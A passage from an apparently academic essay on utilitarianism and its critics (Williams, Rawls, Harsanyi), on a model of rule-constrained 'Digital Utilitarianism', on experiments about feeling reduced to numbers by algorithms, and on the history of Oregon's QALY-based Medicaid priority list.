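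Williams thinks that utilitarians must tell George to take the job and Jim to shoot. He thinks they are wrong about George but probably right about Jim. In both cases, he objects that they find the answer obvious and ignore the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves. To a utilitarian, it makes no basic difference whether Jim kills someone or Pedro does so because Jim refused. Utilitarians hold Jim as responsible for deaths he could have prevented as for deaths he causes, a doctrine Williams calls negative responsibility.

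Some of a person's projects are mere tastes, and Williams thinks it perfectly reasonable to weigh those against other people's. Others are what he calls commitments, such as devotion to a person, a cause or a career, which people may build their lives around. A utilitarian has to treat even these as one satisfaction among many and give them up whenever other people's projects outweigh them. Williams says this turns George into "a channel between the input of everyone's projects" and the best available result, and calls it an attack on his integrity, in the literal sense of the unity between his convictions and his actions.

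A utilitarian can answer that George's distress should be counted too. Williams replies that if taking the job is right, George's guilt rests on a mistake by utilitarian standards, so a consistent utilitarian should give it little or no weight. His more important reply is that George's horror of the weapons expresses his belief that the work is wrong. If George comes to treat it as just an unpleasant feeling to weigh against his salary, he has already stopped seeing the work as he did.

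### Utilitarians with friends

*The Alienation Objection* adapts an example from the philosopher Michael Stocker. A man visits a friend in hospital and explains that he came because he calculated that he could do more good there, not because he was personally concerned. The soup kitchen already had enough staff that day.

In 1984 the philosopher Peter Railton replied that a utilitarian needn't calculate before visiting a friend. His "sophisticated consequentialist" visits because he cares about his friend, but would try to lead a different sort of life if he came to think that his present one was morally indefensible. Such attachments also tend to increase the total good, because people who cut themselves off from everyone they love are likely to become depressed and do less good. Most people would give up a friendship if keeping it meant terrible harm to others, so Railton's condition is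 less cold than it may sound.

Stocker's complaint goes further, because the man's reason for visiting still differs from what his own theory says makes the visit right. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell answers that "overall well-being" is only shorthand for the well-being of individuals, each of whom matters, so wanting to cheer up this particular friend is already the right reason. That seems a good answer for the hospital visitor, but it helps George less. If he is moved by concern for the people the weapons might kill, a utilitarian who follows Chappell can tell him that he would help them most by taking the job and working slowly.

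Venkatesh (2024), in *Williams's Integrity Objection as a Psychological Problem*, reads the objection as being about what utilitarians can be like psychologically. A commitment limits the options a person is willing to consider, so George can't be committed to opposing the weapons if he is ready to drop his opposition whenever doing so would score higher. Venkatesh thinks this is a real difficulty, but he points out that dropping a commitment causes large losses that utilitarians can count. It may shake George's sense of who he is and end decades of useful voting, marching and arguing. Suppose these losses come to 45. Accepting the job then scores 155 and refusing it 160, so George should refuse.

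Williams would agree with the verdict but not with how George reached it, because whether George may keep the conviction he has built his life around would depend on how hard his rival works. If the rival were a little more zealous, so that refusing left the weapons' potential victims worse off by another 10, accepting would have the higher total, 155 to 150.

Venkatesh answers more forcefully in *Against commitment* that utilitarianism isn't alone in requiring us to treat our projects as dispensable. Because people depend on one another so heavily, several attractive non-utilitarian principles require it too. In *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature of Persons*, Venkatesh considers three, which concern rescuing people, not using them as instruments, and taking responsibility for injustice. An opera lover who found that her opera house relied on forced labour would have to be ready to stop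 going, whatever opera meant to her. If Venkatesh is right, Williams's argument also counts against much of ordinary morality. Williams might have accepted that. Łukomska (2022), in *Moralność wyalienowana*, a Polish study of his critique, treats it as part of a wider attack on the idea that morality consists in submitting to duty.

Still, being willing to give something up is different from regarding it as one satisfaction among billions. A mother can be willing to miss her son's school play to save a drowning stranger without thinking the play should matter to her only as much as any other child's.

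### One person's loss and another's gain

A visit to the dentist is unpleasant today but prevents worse pain later. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* uses this example to explain why prudent people add up gains and losses across their own lives. Utilitarians also add them up across different people. In 1971 the American philosopher John Rawls objected that this ignores the separateness of persons. The dentist's patient benefits from her own suffering, but when one person suffers so that another can gain, the person who suffers is not compensated.

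In *Digital Humanism*, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld (2022) give the example of a badly injured young motorcyclist whose healthy organs could save several other patients. His doctors must do everything they can for him, even though more people would live if he died.

Jim's choice is different because the villager he shoots would have died anyway, so nobody loses anything for the sake of the others. If Jim picked the victim by lot, every villager would go from certain death to a 95% chance of survival. Someone can therefore accept Rawls's objection and be appalled at the idea of taking the motorcyclist's organs, but still think that Jim should shoot.

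Williams and Amartya Sen later argued in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982) that utilitarians lose track of individuals in three stages. First, utilitarians replace everything about each person's situation with one number. Then they add the numbers, so a total of 100 could mean that two people have 50 each or that one of them has everything. Finally, they judge every act, rule and institution by the total, so it no longer matters who did what to whom. People are then just the locations of their utilities, and count as individuals no more than separate petrol tanks do in a country's fuel statistics.

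In one example, Mr A doesn't want to read a book, and wants even more strongly that Ms B not read it. If his wish about her reading has a strength of 8 and her wish to read it has a strength of 5, the total satisfaction is higher if she doesn't read it. But most people would say that what she reads is her own business.

In *Value Receptacles*, Chappell denies that utilitarians have to think of people as containers for well-being. If well-being matters only because each person does, a surgeon who lets one patient die to save five has still lost someone irreplaceable, and should mourn him. Chappell also argues that an early death is bad for reasons beyond the good experiences it prevents, which classical utilitarians could not account for. These arguments are a good reply to the charge that utilitarians treat people as interchangeable. They are a weaker reply to the objection that gains to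 others don't compensate the person who loses, since the surgeon's mourning does not benefit the patient who died.

### Counting everyone equally

The economist John Harsanyi thought that adding up utilities was a way of taking everyone seriously. In his chapter of Sen and Williams's book, he asks us to choose between two societies without knowing who we would be in either, but with an equal chance of being anyone. If a society has *n* members with utilities *U*₁ to *U*ₙ, the expected utility of joining it is

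(*U*₁ + *U*₂ + … + *U*ₙ) / *n*

A rational chooser therefore prefers the society with the highest average. Rawls used a very similar thought experiment but concluded that people in this position should make the worst outcome as good as possible. Suppose one society gives its two members 30 and 90, and another gives them 50 each. Harsanyi would choose the first, which averages 60, while someone following Rawls's rule would choose the second. Harsanyi considered that rule highly irrational. But his own chooser treats other people's lives as lives she might have had and weighs them as she would weigh risks to herself, and Rawls rejects this step from one life to many.

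Harsanyi also proved a theorem. Assume that everyone's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility, and that the moral preferences of somebody judging on society's behalf obey them too. Assume also that this judge prefers A to B whenever at least one person prefers A and nobody prefers B. Then a weighted sum represents the judge's ranking:

*W* = *a*₁*U*₁ + *a*₂*U*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*U*ₙ

All the weights are positive, and if the judge has to treat everyone alike, they are equal.

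The second assumption is the most doubtful. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond asked why a moral judge should obey the independence axiom. Suppose two equally ill patients need the only dose of a drug. If giving it to one is as good as giving it to the other, the axiom implies that tossing a coin to decide is no better than simply choosing one of them. Yet many people think the coin toss is fairer, because it gives both patients a chance.

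Even so, Harsanyi's view is partly right. Adding up utilities requires comparing how much different people stand to gain, and Harsanyi regards a willingness to do this as an admission that other people "are just as real as we are". An official who counts everyone equally can't ignore a nurse because she is poor, foreign or unpopular. Łukomska quotes the philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer on the causes that utilitarians took up, including better prisons, help for the poor, property rights for married women and legal protection for animals. In each case, the utilitarians wanted to count the interests of those whom the law had largely neglected. But respect must involve more than equal weight. The total goes against the motorcyclist because his life counts for exactly as much as each of the other patients' lives.

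### Which wants should count

Williams imagines a majority so prejudiced that its members can't bear even to know that a small, harmless minority is there. Suppose that expelling ten people would give each of 1,000 bigots one unit of satisfaction and take 50 units from each of the ten. Expelling them would then raise total satisfaction, because the bigots would gain 1,000 units and the ten would lose 500.

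Harsanyi would leave the bigots' wish out of the sum. He thinks utilitarians owe things to other people out of general goodwill, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige anybody to help him hurt another. He therefore excludes preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. The bigots still belong to the moral community, and their other wants still count.

Sen and Williams reply that this exclusion is a moral judgement, which Harsanyi couldn't have got from the form of the preferences alone. It is also hard to decide which other preferences to exclude. Two nurses competing for one post each want something that will disappoint the other, though neither is malicious. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi goes further and excludes all "external" preferences, roughly those about other people's lives, from the social total. That excludes Mr A's wish about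 Ms B's reading. But George's opposition to chemical weapons is also largely about other people's lives, and if it is excluded too, his row in the table leaves out what he cares about most. Williams had warned in 1973 that a utilitarian who discounts such projects leaves a vast hole between selfish wants and general benevolence.

Some people want too little. A person living under a harsh regime may not dare to want freedom, as Sen and Williams point out, or may never have had the experiences that would make her want it. Philosophers call such wants adaptive preferences. The political theorist Jon Elster compared them to the attitude of the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

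Suppose a nurse has worked nights for twenty years because her managers always gave the day shifts to others, and she has stopped hoping for anything else. She says a day shift would be worth 2 to her, while a colleague who has always worked days says keeping them is worth 10. A scheduling program that adds up these scores counts both women equally and leaves the first on nights. Adding up the scores makes her position worse, but even if she were the only nurse in the hospital, a program that followed her preferences would give little weight to improving her shifts.

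Harsanyi's remedy is to use informed preferences, the ones a person would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. A man with pneumonia who asks for a useless drug has an informed preference for the one that works. When a person's own preferences don't settle the matter, Harsanyi suggests looking at what other knowledgeable people prefer. If nearly everyone who has worked both shifts prefers days, the night nurse probably would too.

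But she may know well what day shifts are like. She has lost the habit of wanting them, and more information may not bring it back. Harsanyi could set her preference aside as "spurious", as he does with wants that come from self-deception or compulsion. But the more a program corrects people's preferences in this way, the less it gives them what they actually want. Sen and Williams warn that people may never adopt their supposedly true preferences, in which case the right policy would leave them permanently dissatisfied.

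Harsanyi didn't want officials to run people's lives on this basis. He thought it morally wrong to make a competent adult live by somebody else's values, and would allow force for a person's own good only to prevent utterly intolerable damage. In his view, he could refuse to buy an alcoholic another drink, but had no right to stop him drinking by force. By this standard, the health service may encourage the night nurse to ask for day shifts, but must not send her to another city because it thinks she would be happier there.

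John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian of the generation after Bentham, raised a more basic objection in *On Liberty* (1859). He wrote that human nature is not "a machine to be built after a model" but a tree, which needs to grow on all sides. He thought that a sensible person's way of arranging his life is best because it is his own, even if it isn't the best in itself. He also argued that people develop their judgement by choosing, and that those who let the world choose for them need only the ability to imitate.

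Mill's protest counts against the nurses' program even on utilitarian grounds, and it is separate from any objection to adding people together. If part of what makes a post good for a nurse is that she chose it, a program that assigns the post can't give her that part, however accurate its scores. If a modeller included her having chosen the post among the outcomes, the highest total might come from asking her to choose.

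### "Digital Utilitarianism" and a rule against killing

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld apply the case against utilitarianism to software. In what they call "Digital Utilitarianism", an "intelligent" system maximises expected value using utility and probability functions that its designer can adjust. They illustrate this with the film *I, Robot*, in which a computer called VIKI tries to save humanity from itself by confining people to their homes and having robots shoot those who fight back. They object that utilitarians treat all people as one collective and overlook the fact that each person is the author of his or her own life.

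This doesn't follow from the two functions. The nurse's table in Section 1 contained both but represented only her own wants and beliefs. A program that books flights for one traveller can maximise expected utility without adding different people's utilities together. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld themselves say that a utility function can represent an agent's preferences whatever motivates them, so one should be able to represent the preferences of a doctor who refuses to take the motorcyclist's organs. They are really objecting to judging decisions solely by their consequences, which a designer can avoid.

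Suppose a designer wants to write a rule against killing into a model of Jim's choice. Every death costs 1, and the designer tries several ways of scoring the options:

| Rule | Jim shoots one | Jim refuses | What the model selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count deaths | −1 | −20 | Shoot |
| Also subtract 100 for each killing by anyone | −101 | −2,020 | Shoot |
| Instead, subtract 100 only for each killing by Jim | −101 | −20 | Refuse |
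| The same rule, with 200 villagers | −101 | −200 | Shoot |
| Rule out any option in which Jim kills, then count deaths | Not allowed | −20 | Refuse |

Penalising every killing doesn't stop Jim from killing, because Pedro would kill more people. Jim refuses only when the score depends on who does the killing, the distinction Williams accused utilitarians of ignoring. A penalty of 100 is also outweighed once enough lives are at stake, whereas forbidding the option stops Jim however many villagers would die. No ordinary utility function can reproduce this ban for every gamble, since the ban violates the continuity axiom from Section 2. But a programmer can enforce it by deleting the forbidden options before the program starts maximising.

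The designer would still have to decide how the rule should handle risk. If the rule forbids any chance of killing, Jim can never drive a car. If it forbids only chances above 5%, he may do two things that each carry an independent 3% risk if he decides on each one separately, but he may not adopt a plan to do both, because the combined risk is 5.9%.

Harsanyi would derive a rule of this kind from the goal of maximising the total. He was a rule utilitarian, so he thought people should follow whichever general rules would make society best off if everyone followed them. A society that let surgeons take patients' organs would presumably be worse off, because people would be afraid to go to hospital. Harsanyi concludes that nobody may violate rights just because it would be useful, except in extreme emergencies. This protects the motorcyclist in practice, but only because of how the rule affects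 everyone else, whereas Rawls would say the doctors owe that protection to the motorcyclist himself.

Part of the objection to Digital Utilitarianism therefore still holds, because a constraint doesn't include the reason for it. Venkatesh discusses the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's example of a man who would inherit money from his rich uncle. Scanlon argues that the man shouldn't weigh the money against the wrongness of hiding his uncle's medicine, because the money is no reason to hide it. Deleting the option is closer to this than giving it a penalty of 100. But a program would delete any option in the same way, even one that involved wearing a hat, so a person has to know why killing is forbidden.

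A rule against killing also gives the nurse no say over where she works. The designer would need another rule, that the program may not move a nurse without her consent. The mathematics allows this as well. The program would then search only among posts that the nurses had accepted, which would make it more like an employment agency than like VIKI. Some wards might be short of staff, and the total might be lower. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld are right that if a program is built only to maximise the total, nothing in its objective justifies this loss. The people who build it have to decide that a nurse's refusal is final, even when moving her would raise the total.

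## Experiments on how people react to being reduced to numbers

If a program moves a nurse to another city without her consent, it may wrong her whether or not she feels insulted. Psychologists and economists have studied such feelings as a separate question, asking whether people feel less human when someone judges them by a formula. They have also studied whether people who calculate treat others worse.

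### Judged by a formula

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, asked 19 people in a British city to think aloud about 15 invented cases. In each, a computer had decided against someone, for example by refusing a loan or promotion. The title comes from a participant who complained that one decision ignored a man's actual ability. Several participants objected more to the use of statistics than to the use of a computer. One thought it unfair to judge a man by comparing him with others, because "he isn't the same person". Some accepted a refusal if it followed from the applicant's own conduct or showed him what he could change.

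None of the cases had a human decision maker for comparison, so some of the annoyance may have been about the refusals themselves. The researchers also ran online studies with 325 and 65 people, but these didn't measure dignity. The researchers had dropped questions about respectful treatment, such as whether people had been able to express their views, because early testers found them hard to apply to a computer.

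In five experiments reported in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) told some people that an algorithm made a decision and others that humans made it. The table shows how much less fair people found the first option in each row than the second. The gap is the difference between the average ratings, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings vary.

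| What people compared | Participants | Gap in fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm or managers choosing whom to promote or lay off | 199 online | 0.50 |
| Algorithm or human team judging staff | 1,654 university employees | 0.11 |
| Numbers or personal qualities as the criteria | The same employees | 0.18 |
| Mainly an algorithm or mainly humans setting bonuses | 189 online | 0.47 |
| Algorithm or manager reviewing performance | 197 students | 0.39 |
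| Algorithm or human scoring a job interview | 213 students | None overall |

The university study is the most useful because it separated the effect of using numbers from the effect of using an algorithm. Employees, who knew that changes to personnel policy were coming, read about a new way to decide pay, promotions and layoffs. Some read that the criteria were profitability, hours worked and projects completed, others that they were leadership, attitude and potential. Using numbers lowered the fairness ratings even when a human team did the judging, and using an algorithm lowered them even when it considered personal qualities. But both effects were small. With a gap of 0.18 standard deviations, a random employee from the "personal qualities" group would give a higher rating than one from the "numbers" group about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the criteria made no difference. Only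 about 16% of the invited staff took part.

The performance review study came closest to measuring whether people felt dehumanised. Students imagined going through a review and rated statements such as "this evaluation process would just reduce me to a number". They agreed with these statements more when the reviewer was an algorithm than when it was a manager, by 0.75, although both considered the same information, including a video in which employees could put their results in context. In the study of promotions and layoffs, people guessed that the algorithm considered more factors than the managers did, about 7.5 against 6, but gave less consideration to leadership, attitude and potential, so the complaint doesn't seem to be that formulas consider too little.

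Letting a manager adjust the algorithm's bonuses by up to 10% did little to make them seem fairer. People were happier when humans decided the bonuses and could consult the algorithm. The health service would therefore gain little goodwill by letting a manager make small changes to its program's assignments.

### When people prefer the formula

In a field experiment at an Alibaba warehouse, which Bing Bai, Hengchen Dai and colleagues published in 2022, either a machine or a person gave workers lists of goods to collect, following the same rule. The workers rated the machine's method as fairer by about one standard deviation, and those who used it worked roughly 16% to 18% faster. They presumably knew that a person handing out lists can have favourites. Roshni Raveendhran and Nathanael Fast found in 2021 that people also accept tracking at work more readily when only software does it, because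 they worry less that someone will judge them.

People may mind an algorithm that shares out work much less than one that rates them. In *Deployment of Algorithms in Management Tasks Reduces Prosocial Motivation*, Granulo, Caprioli and colleagues ran five preregistered studies with 3,153 people and found that algorithmic management made people less willing to help their colleagues. In the study that compared management tasks, this happened when the algorithm helped evaluate performance but not when it helped plan work (TUM School of Management, 2024). According to HackerNoon's *The Human Toll of Algorithmic Management*, the researchers attribute the drop to people seeing their co-workers more as tools. If so, the harm goes beyond hurt feelings, because people who work under a formula start to treat one another as tools, which is on Nussbaum's list.

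The same distinction matters for the nurses' program, which assigns posts but has to score what nurses want in order to do so. Nurses might see it as a fair way to draw up a rota or as an assessment of themselves.

Being evaluated by an AI can also reduce people's effort. For *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, Abel, Dawi and colleagues recruited 1,491 volunteers to write fundraising messages for a hunger charity. Those with little commitment to the work put in 11% to 14% less effort when an AI, rather than a person, evaluated their messages.

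There is less evidence about how people see themselves. A review, *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, cites an experiment suggesting that people see other humans as less human when AI agents seem more human. This effect would come from comparing people with machines, and it could happen without anyone reducing a person to a number.

### Thinking like an economist

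In *The bedside manner of homo economicus*, Molinsky, Grant and Margolis (2012) tested whether thinking about economics makes people less compassionate. They asked 50 managers to unscramble sentences. For about half of the managers, many of the sentences were about economics, such as "analyze costs and benefits". The managers then wrote to an imaginary employee who had hoped to move to Los Angeles to be near his family, but the company was sending him to Atlanta. Raters who didn't know which sentences each manager had seen scored the messages for compassion from 1 to 7. The economics group averaged 2.8 and the others 3.8.

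In a second experiment, 80 students wrote letters to people who were losing a $3,000 scholarship. Those who had just used economic words in a story scored 5.9, compared with 6.6 for the others. In a third, 137 economics students said how long they would spend breaking bad news in person. The economic sentences cut the average from 30 minutes to 24.5 when the news was a lost scholarship, but made no significant difference when it was a lost place on the football team.

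These results are weaker than they look. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the economic words had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Every comparison above that met this standard had a p-value between about 0.03 and 0.05. If the effect were real and the experiments were large enough to detect it reliably, some of the p-values should have been much lower.

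The method also has a poor record. Molinsky and colleagues cite an experiment in which people walked more slowly after unscrambling sentences with words related to old age. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues timed walkers automatically in 2012 and could not reproduce the result. Another experiment had reported that reminders of money made people more supportive of the existing social order. In 2014 a project called Many Labs tested over 6,000 people and found no sign of this effect.

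Studying economics for years should affect people more than unscrambling a few sentences. Molinsky and colleagues cite a 1993 finding by Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan that economists cooperated less than other people in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. Conversable Economist's *Does Economics Make You a Bad Person* (2014) mentions one explanation, that people who are more selfish, or readier to admit it, choose to study economics. That choice can't fully explain the finding if Ifcher and Zarghamee (2018), in *The rapid evolution of homo economicus*, are right that even brief exposure to standard economic assumptions makes behaviour more self-interested.

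But studies of courses have mostly found little or no effect. Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier found that business students at the University of Zurich donated to social funds less often than other students, but the gap was there from the start and did not grow as they studied. Daniele Girardi and colleagues tested students before and after microeconomics courses and compared them with students on another course. They found no detectable effect on selfishness or on how selfish students thought other people were. In 1996, Anthony Yezer and colleagues found that economics students were more likely than others to post a "lost" envelope containing cash. The fear that using the theory makes people inhuman therefore has little support, although taking a course is different from maximising a score all day at work.

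### Taboo trade-offs

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied what he called taboo trade-offs, in which someone weighs money against something people hold sacred. In an experiment he and his colleagues published in 2000, participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars either on a liver transplant for a boy called Johnny or on the hospital's other needs. Participants condemned him if he chose the other needs. Even if he saved Johnny, they thought worse of him if he had deliberated for a long time than if he had decided at once. But when he had to choose between Johnny and another dying child, they thought better of him for taking his time.

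The quick administrator and the slow one both save Johnny, so one utility function could describe both choices. People are offended that the slow one treated Johnny's price as an open question, as a modeller must when putting a life and a sum of money on the same scale. In 1997 Tetlock and the anthropologist Alan Fiske argued that people react this way when someone applies market rules to a relationship that works by other rules. Naming the sum for which one would drop a friend is an example. A nurse who won't say how much extra pay would make up for leaving her father may be reacting in the same way. If so, a modeller who treats her silence as missing data and fills it with an estimate has misunderstood her.

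However, outrage is not a reliable guide to what is wrong. The hospital's million dollars might have paid for treatment that saved several other children. If readers knew it would, they would probably want the administrator to think hard about the same choice.

### Trusting someone who adds up the consequences

In *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016) tested whether people distrust those who would kill one person to save more. Participants played a trust game, in which one player receives a few cents and can send some to a partner. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, and the partner decides how much to return. Before playing, participants learned how their partner had answered a moral dilemma.

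| What the partner was asked to judge | Participants | Sent to a partner against the killing | Sent to a partner in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a man off a bridge to stop a trolley that will kill five | 144 | 59% | 40% |
| Dropping him through a trapdoor instead | 101 | 67% | 56% |
| Diverting the trolley onto a track where it will kill one | 122 | 53% | 59% |
| Stabbing a trapped soldier who begs not to be left to torturers | 145 | 51% | 64% |

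In the third row, the difference is too small to rule out chance. A larger experiment with 740 people again found a gap for the bridge (0.31 standard deviations), but no clear gap for the diverted trolley. So people distrust someone who would use a man's body as a tool, but not everyone who counts lives, and they prefer someone who would kill the soldier to spare him torture. Most people would probably make a similar distinction between taking the motorcyclist's organs and Jim's choice in Section 7, where the villagers are begging him to shoot.

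In an experiment with 292 people, participants thought better of a partner who favoured pushing the man if the partner had found the decision very difficult, although they didn't send that partner significantly more money. Like Tetlock's readers, they seem to care about how someone reached a decision as well as what they decided.

FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, a record of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the main finding, which succeeded. Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023) complicate that finding in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*. They had 930 people play with eight partners each, and varied details such as how many people the sacrifice would save. Trust depended most on whether the partner agreed with the participant. People who would make the sacrifice themselves trusted others who would do the same, whereas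 in most of the original experiments such people had shown no clear preference.

The distrust may also be undeserved. *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma* (Capraro, Sippel and colleagues, 2018) found that people expected those who refused to drop the man to be more trustworthy and generous, but those who refused were no more trustworthy or generous than the others.

In Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, Daniel Kahneman suggests that someone who judges by consequences seems unreliable because he might decide to break a rule when dealing with you. Daily Nous' *Deontologists, Utilitarians, and Predictability* (2021) describes research consistent with this, in which people judged utilitarians to be no less moral once the experimenters made them seem predictable. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* summarises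 four studies with over 2,600 people, in which participants trusted advisers less when their advice was utilitarian. They also trusted AI advisers less than human ones who gave the same advice, even though a program with a fixed, published objective ought to do well if predictability makes people trust an adviser.

People also tend to see those who refuse such sacrifices as warm and those who accept them as competent, according to *The Effects of Social Perception on Moral Judgment*. In Haslam's account, warmth is one of the qualities people deny to those they liken to machines, so the person who does the calculating may seem less human too.

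### Feeling reduced and being wronged

*Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) describes an experiment with 382 workers in which an AI manager gave lower ratings than human managers did and cut pay by 40%. The workers were no less motivated and felt no less fairly treated, apparently because a low rating from an AI upset them less than one from a person. The researchers warn that this could allow "silent exploitation", and an employer who surveyed these workers would not detect it.

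A patient who loses a coin toss for the last dose of a drug may feel like a number, because the result didn't depend on anything about her. Many people would still say that the hospital treated her fairly.

Most of these experiments measured fairness, effort or trust, but a person can be satisfied with all three and still be dehumanised. *Perceived algorithmic evaluation and job satisfaction among older employees* distinguishes liking a job from believing that one's employer sees one as a full human being. A well-paid nurse could enjoy her work and still be sure that the health service sees her as replaceable.

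The experiments mostly varied who made a decision or how coldly it was made, and none tested a utility function for the person concerned. The numbers in the university study measured what the employer wanted from its staff, such as profit and long hours, while the nurses' program scores what the nurses want for themselves. People might mind that less, because somebody is at least trying to give them what they want, or more, because a stranger's estimate of how much a nurse loves her father is more intrusive than a count of her hours. To find out, a researcher could offer nurses identical posts and vary whether the offer was based on their stated wishes, their past choices or a manager's opinion, and whether they could refuse.

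## What happened when institutions and AI systems maximised a measure of what people want

The experiments in Section 8 mostly used invented decisions. In real life, governments and companies have also maximised measures of what people want. The best-known examples are health services that rank treatments, social media companies that rank posts, and AI companies that train chatbots on people's approval.

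### What a QALY measures

Quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, are years of life multiplied by a value for the person's health, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. Suppose a woman with severe arthritis has ten years to live and her health has a value of 0.6, which gives her 6 QALYs. A drug that raised the value to 0.8 would give her 8, a gain of 2. If the drug cost £50,000 over the ten years, each extra QALY would cost £25,000. A health service with a limited budget can come close to maximising QALYs by paying for the treatments with the lowest cost per QALY until the money runs out.

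The woman herself doesn't choose the 0.6. In England, patients answer a questionnaire about their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety or depression. As NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) explains, a formula then turns the answers into a value, and researchers fit that formula to the general public's views about which states of health are worse. (NICE is the body that recommends which medicines the National Health Service should pay for.)

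Changing the value of a condition has opposite effects on two kinds of treatment. Here are the QALYs gained by treating someone who would then live for ten years:

| | Condition valued at 0.6 | Condition valued at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Curing the condition | 4 | 2 |
| Saving the life of someone who will still have it | 6 | 8 |

If the public rates a disability as terrible, curing it looks like good value, but saving the lives of people who have it looks like worse value. Rating it as mild reverses this, so no rating avoids both problems.

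### Oregon's first ranking

In 1987 Oregon's legislature stopped paying for organ transplants under Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes, planning to spend the money on care for about 1,200 pregnant women and 1,800 children. A seven-year-old boy with leukaemia died while his family was trying to raise $100,000 for a transplant, though he was not medically eligible for one at the time. Two years later the legislature created a commission of 11 members, appointed by the governor, to rank treatments by importance. The state would insure everyone below the poverty line and pay for treatments from the top of the list down, as far as its budget allowed.

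Congress's Office of Technology Assessment described the commission's method in a 1992 report, which Terdal (2024) reproduces in *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*. The first formula was:

cost per QALY = cost of treatment / (net benefit × years the benefit lasts)

To find the net benefit, doctors estimated how patients would be five years later with and without treatment. The values came from a telephone survey in which 1,001 Oregonians imagined having various problems permanently and rated them from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (good health). On a scale from 0 to 1, needing a walker or wheelchair lowered the value of a person's health by 0.373. Surgery for a child's chronic ear infections cost $1,500 and had a net benefit of 0.241 for 69 years, which is 16.6 QALYs at about $90 each.

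The commission produced a trial ranking in 1990 and then abandoned it. The ranking put surgery for appendicitis and ectopic pregnancy, both of which can kill, at about the same level as dental caps, as Baron and Ubel (2001) describe in *Revising a priority list based on cost-effectiveness*. In *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*, DiPrete and Coffman, who worked on the list for the state, explain that cheap, effective treatments for minor problems, such as crooked teeth from thumb-sucking, ranked above more expensive treatments for very serious illnesses. They concluded that the formula could measure the cost of fixing a problem but not how much it mattered to fix it.

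People overrate small problems on a scale like this, which may have been part of the trouble. Baron and Ubel cite a study in which people gave an average rating of 92 out of 100 to life with a pea-sized cyst on the hand that hurt about once a month. By that rating, curing 13 such cysts would do more good than saving a life. Ratings of one person's health also don't show how people want to share care among many. Someone might rate an illness halfway between death and full health, which makes curing 100 people worth as much as saving 50 lives, but still prefer saving 25 lives to curing 100 people.

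Baron and Ubel tested another explanation, that people pay less attention to cost when they look at a finished list. They had 70 people rate 16 treatments with the costs shown, then gave each person a ranking based on their own ratings. A third of them left the ranking unchanged. The others tended to move expensive treatments up, which resembles the reversals between choosing and pricing in Section 3. But the average correlation between a treatment's cost and its move was only 0.11, so this effect can't explain much of what happened in Oregon.

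### The federal rejection and the revised list

The commission replaced the formula with 17 broad categories of treatment, which it ranked after public meetings. Treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery came first, and those that hardly help came last. Net benefit now determined only the order within each category, and the commissioners then moved individual treatments by hand. The 1991 list had 709 lines, and the legislature funded the first 587.

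Oregon needed federal permission to use the list, and in August 1992 the health secretary, Louis Sullivan, refused. The Department of Health and Human Services objected that the list rested in substantial part on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than other people's (HHS, 1992). This conflicted with the Americans with Disabilities Act. The department's main evidence was the telephone survey, in which people who had experienced a problem thought it less severe than people who had not. It also objected that the commissioners had favoured treatments that restore a patient's independence.

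People with disabilities, who gave the higher ratings, knew what their lives were like, while most of the others were guessing. This is a reason not to dismiss their ratings as adaptive preferences.

It is less clear how much the survey changed the list. The Office of Technology Assessment found that net benefit had surprisingly little effect on the final ranking. When Oregon made a similar argument, the department pointed out that setting every survey value to 0.5 would move more than 120 services at least 30 places, and one of them 161. Both can be right, since most of the 709 services would move fewer than 30 places. But patients would lose a treatment just above the funding line if it dropped one place.

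Oregon's commissioners denied that their method was biased, but they removed the survey. DiPrete and Coffman say that federal lawyers would accept few other measures of a treatment's results, so the commissioners had to rely more on their own judgement. The revision removed some prejudice from the ranking, but also the answers of 1,001 members of the public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Oregon Wins OK to Ration Medical Care*, the approved plan paid for everything down to line 568 of the ranking and extended Medicaid from 240,000 people to 360,000.

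By 2007 the plan had covered over 1.5 million people at one time or another. DiPrete and Coffman credit the ranking for this, which seems too generous. By their own figures, the funded treatments cost about 90% as much as the whole list would have, and a 10% saving can't pay for 50% more patients. The ranking may have helped persuade legislators to find the rest of the money.

The list has 641 lines, 470 of them funded, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Phase-out Plan for the Waiver Authority Related to the Prioritized List* (2026). It will lose its original purpose on 1 January 2027, when federal permission to refuse treatments because of their rank ends. Oregon will then decide by medical necessity, and expects its payments to health plans to rise by only 0.7%. A state law has also barred officials from using QALYs in these decisions since January 2025, as Gingerich (2024) explains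 in *Changes to HERC statute*.

### Current rules and the case for counting

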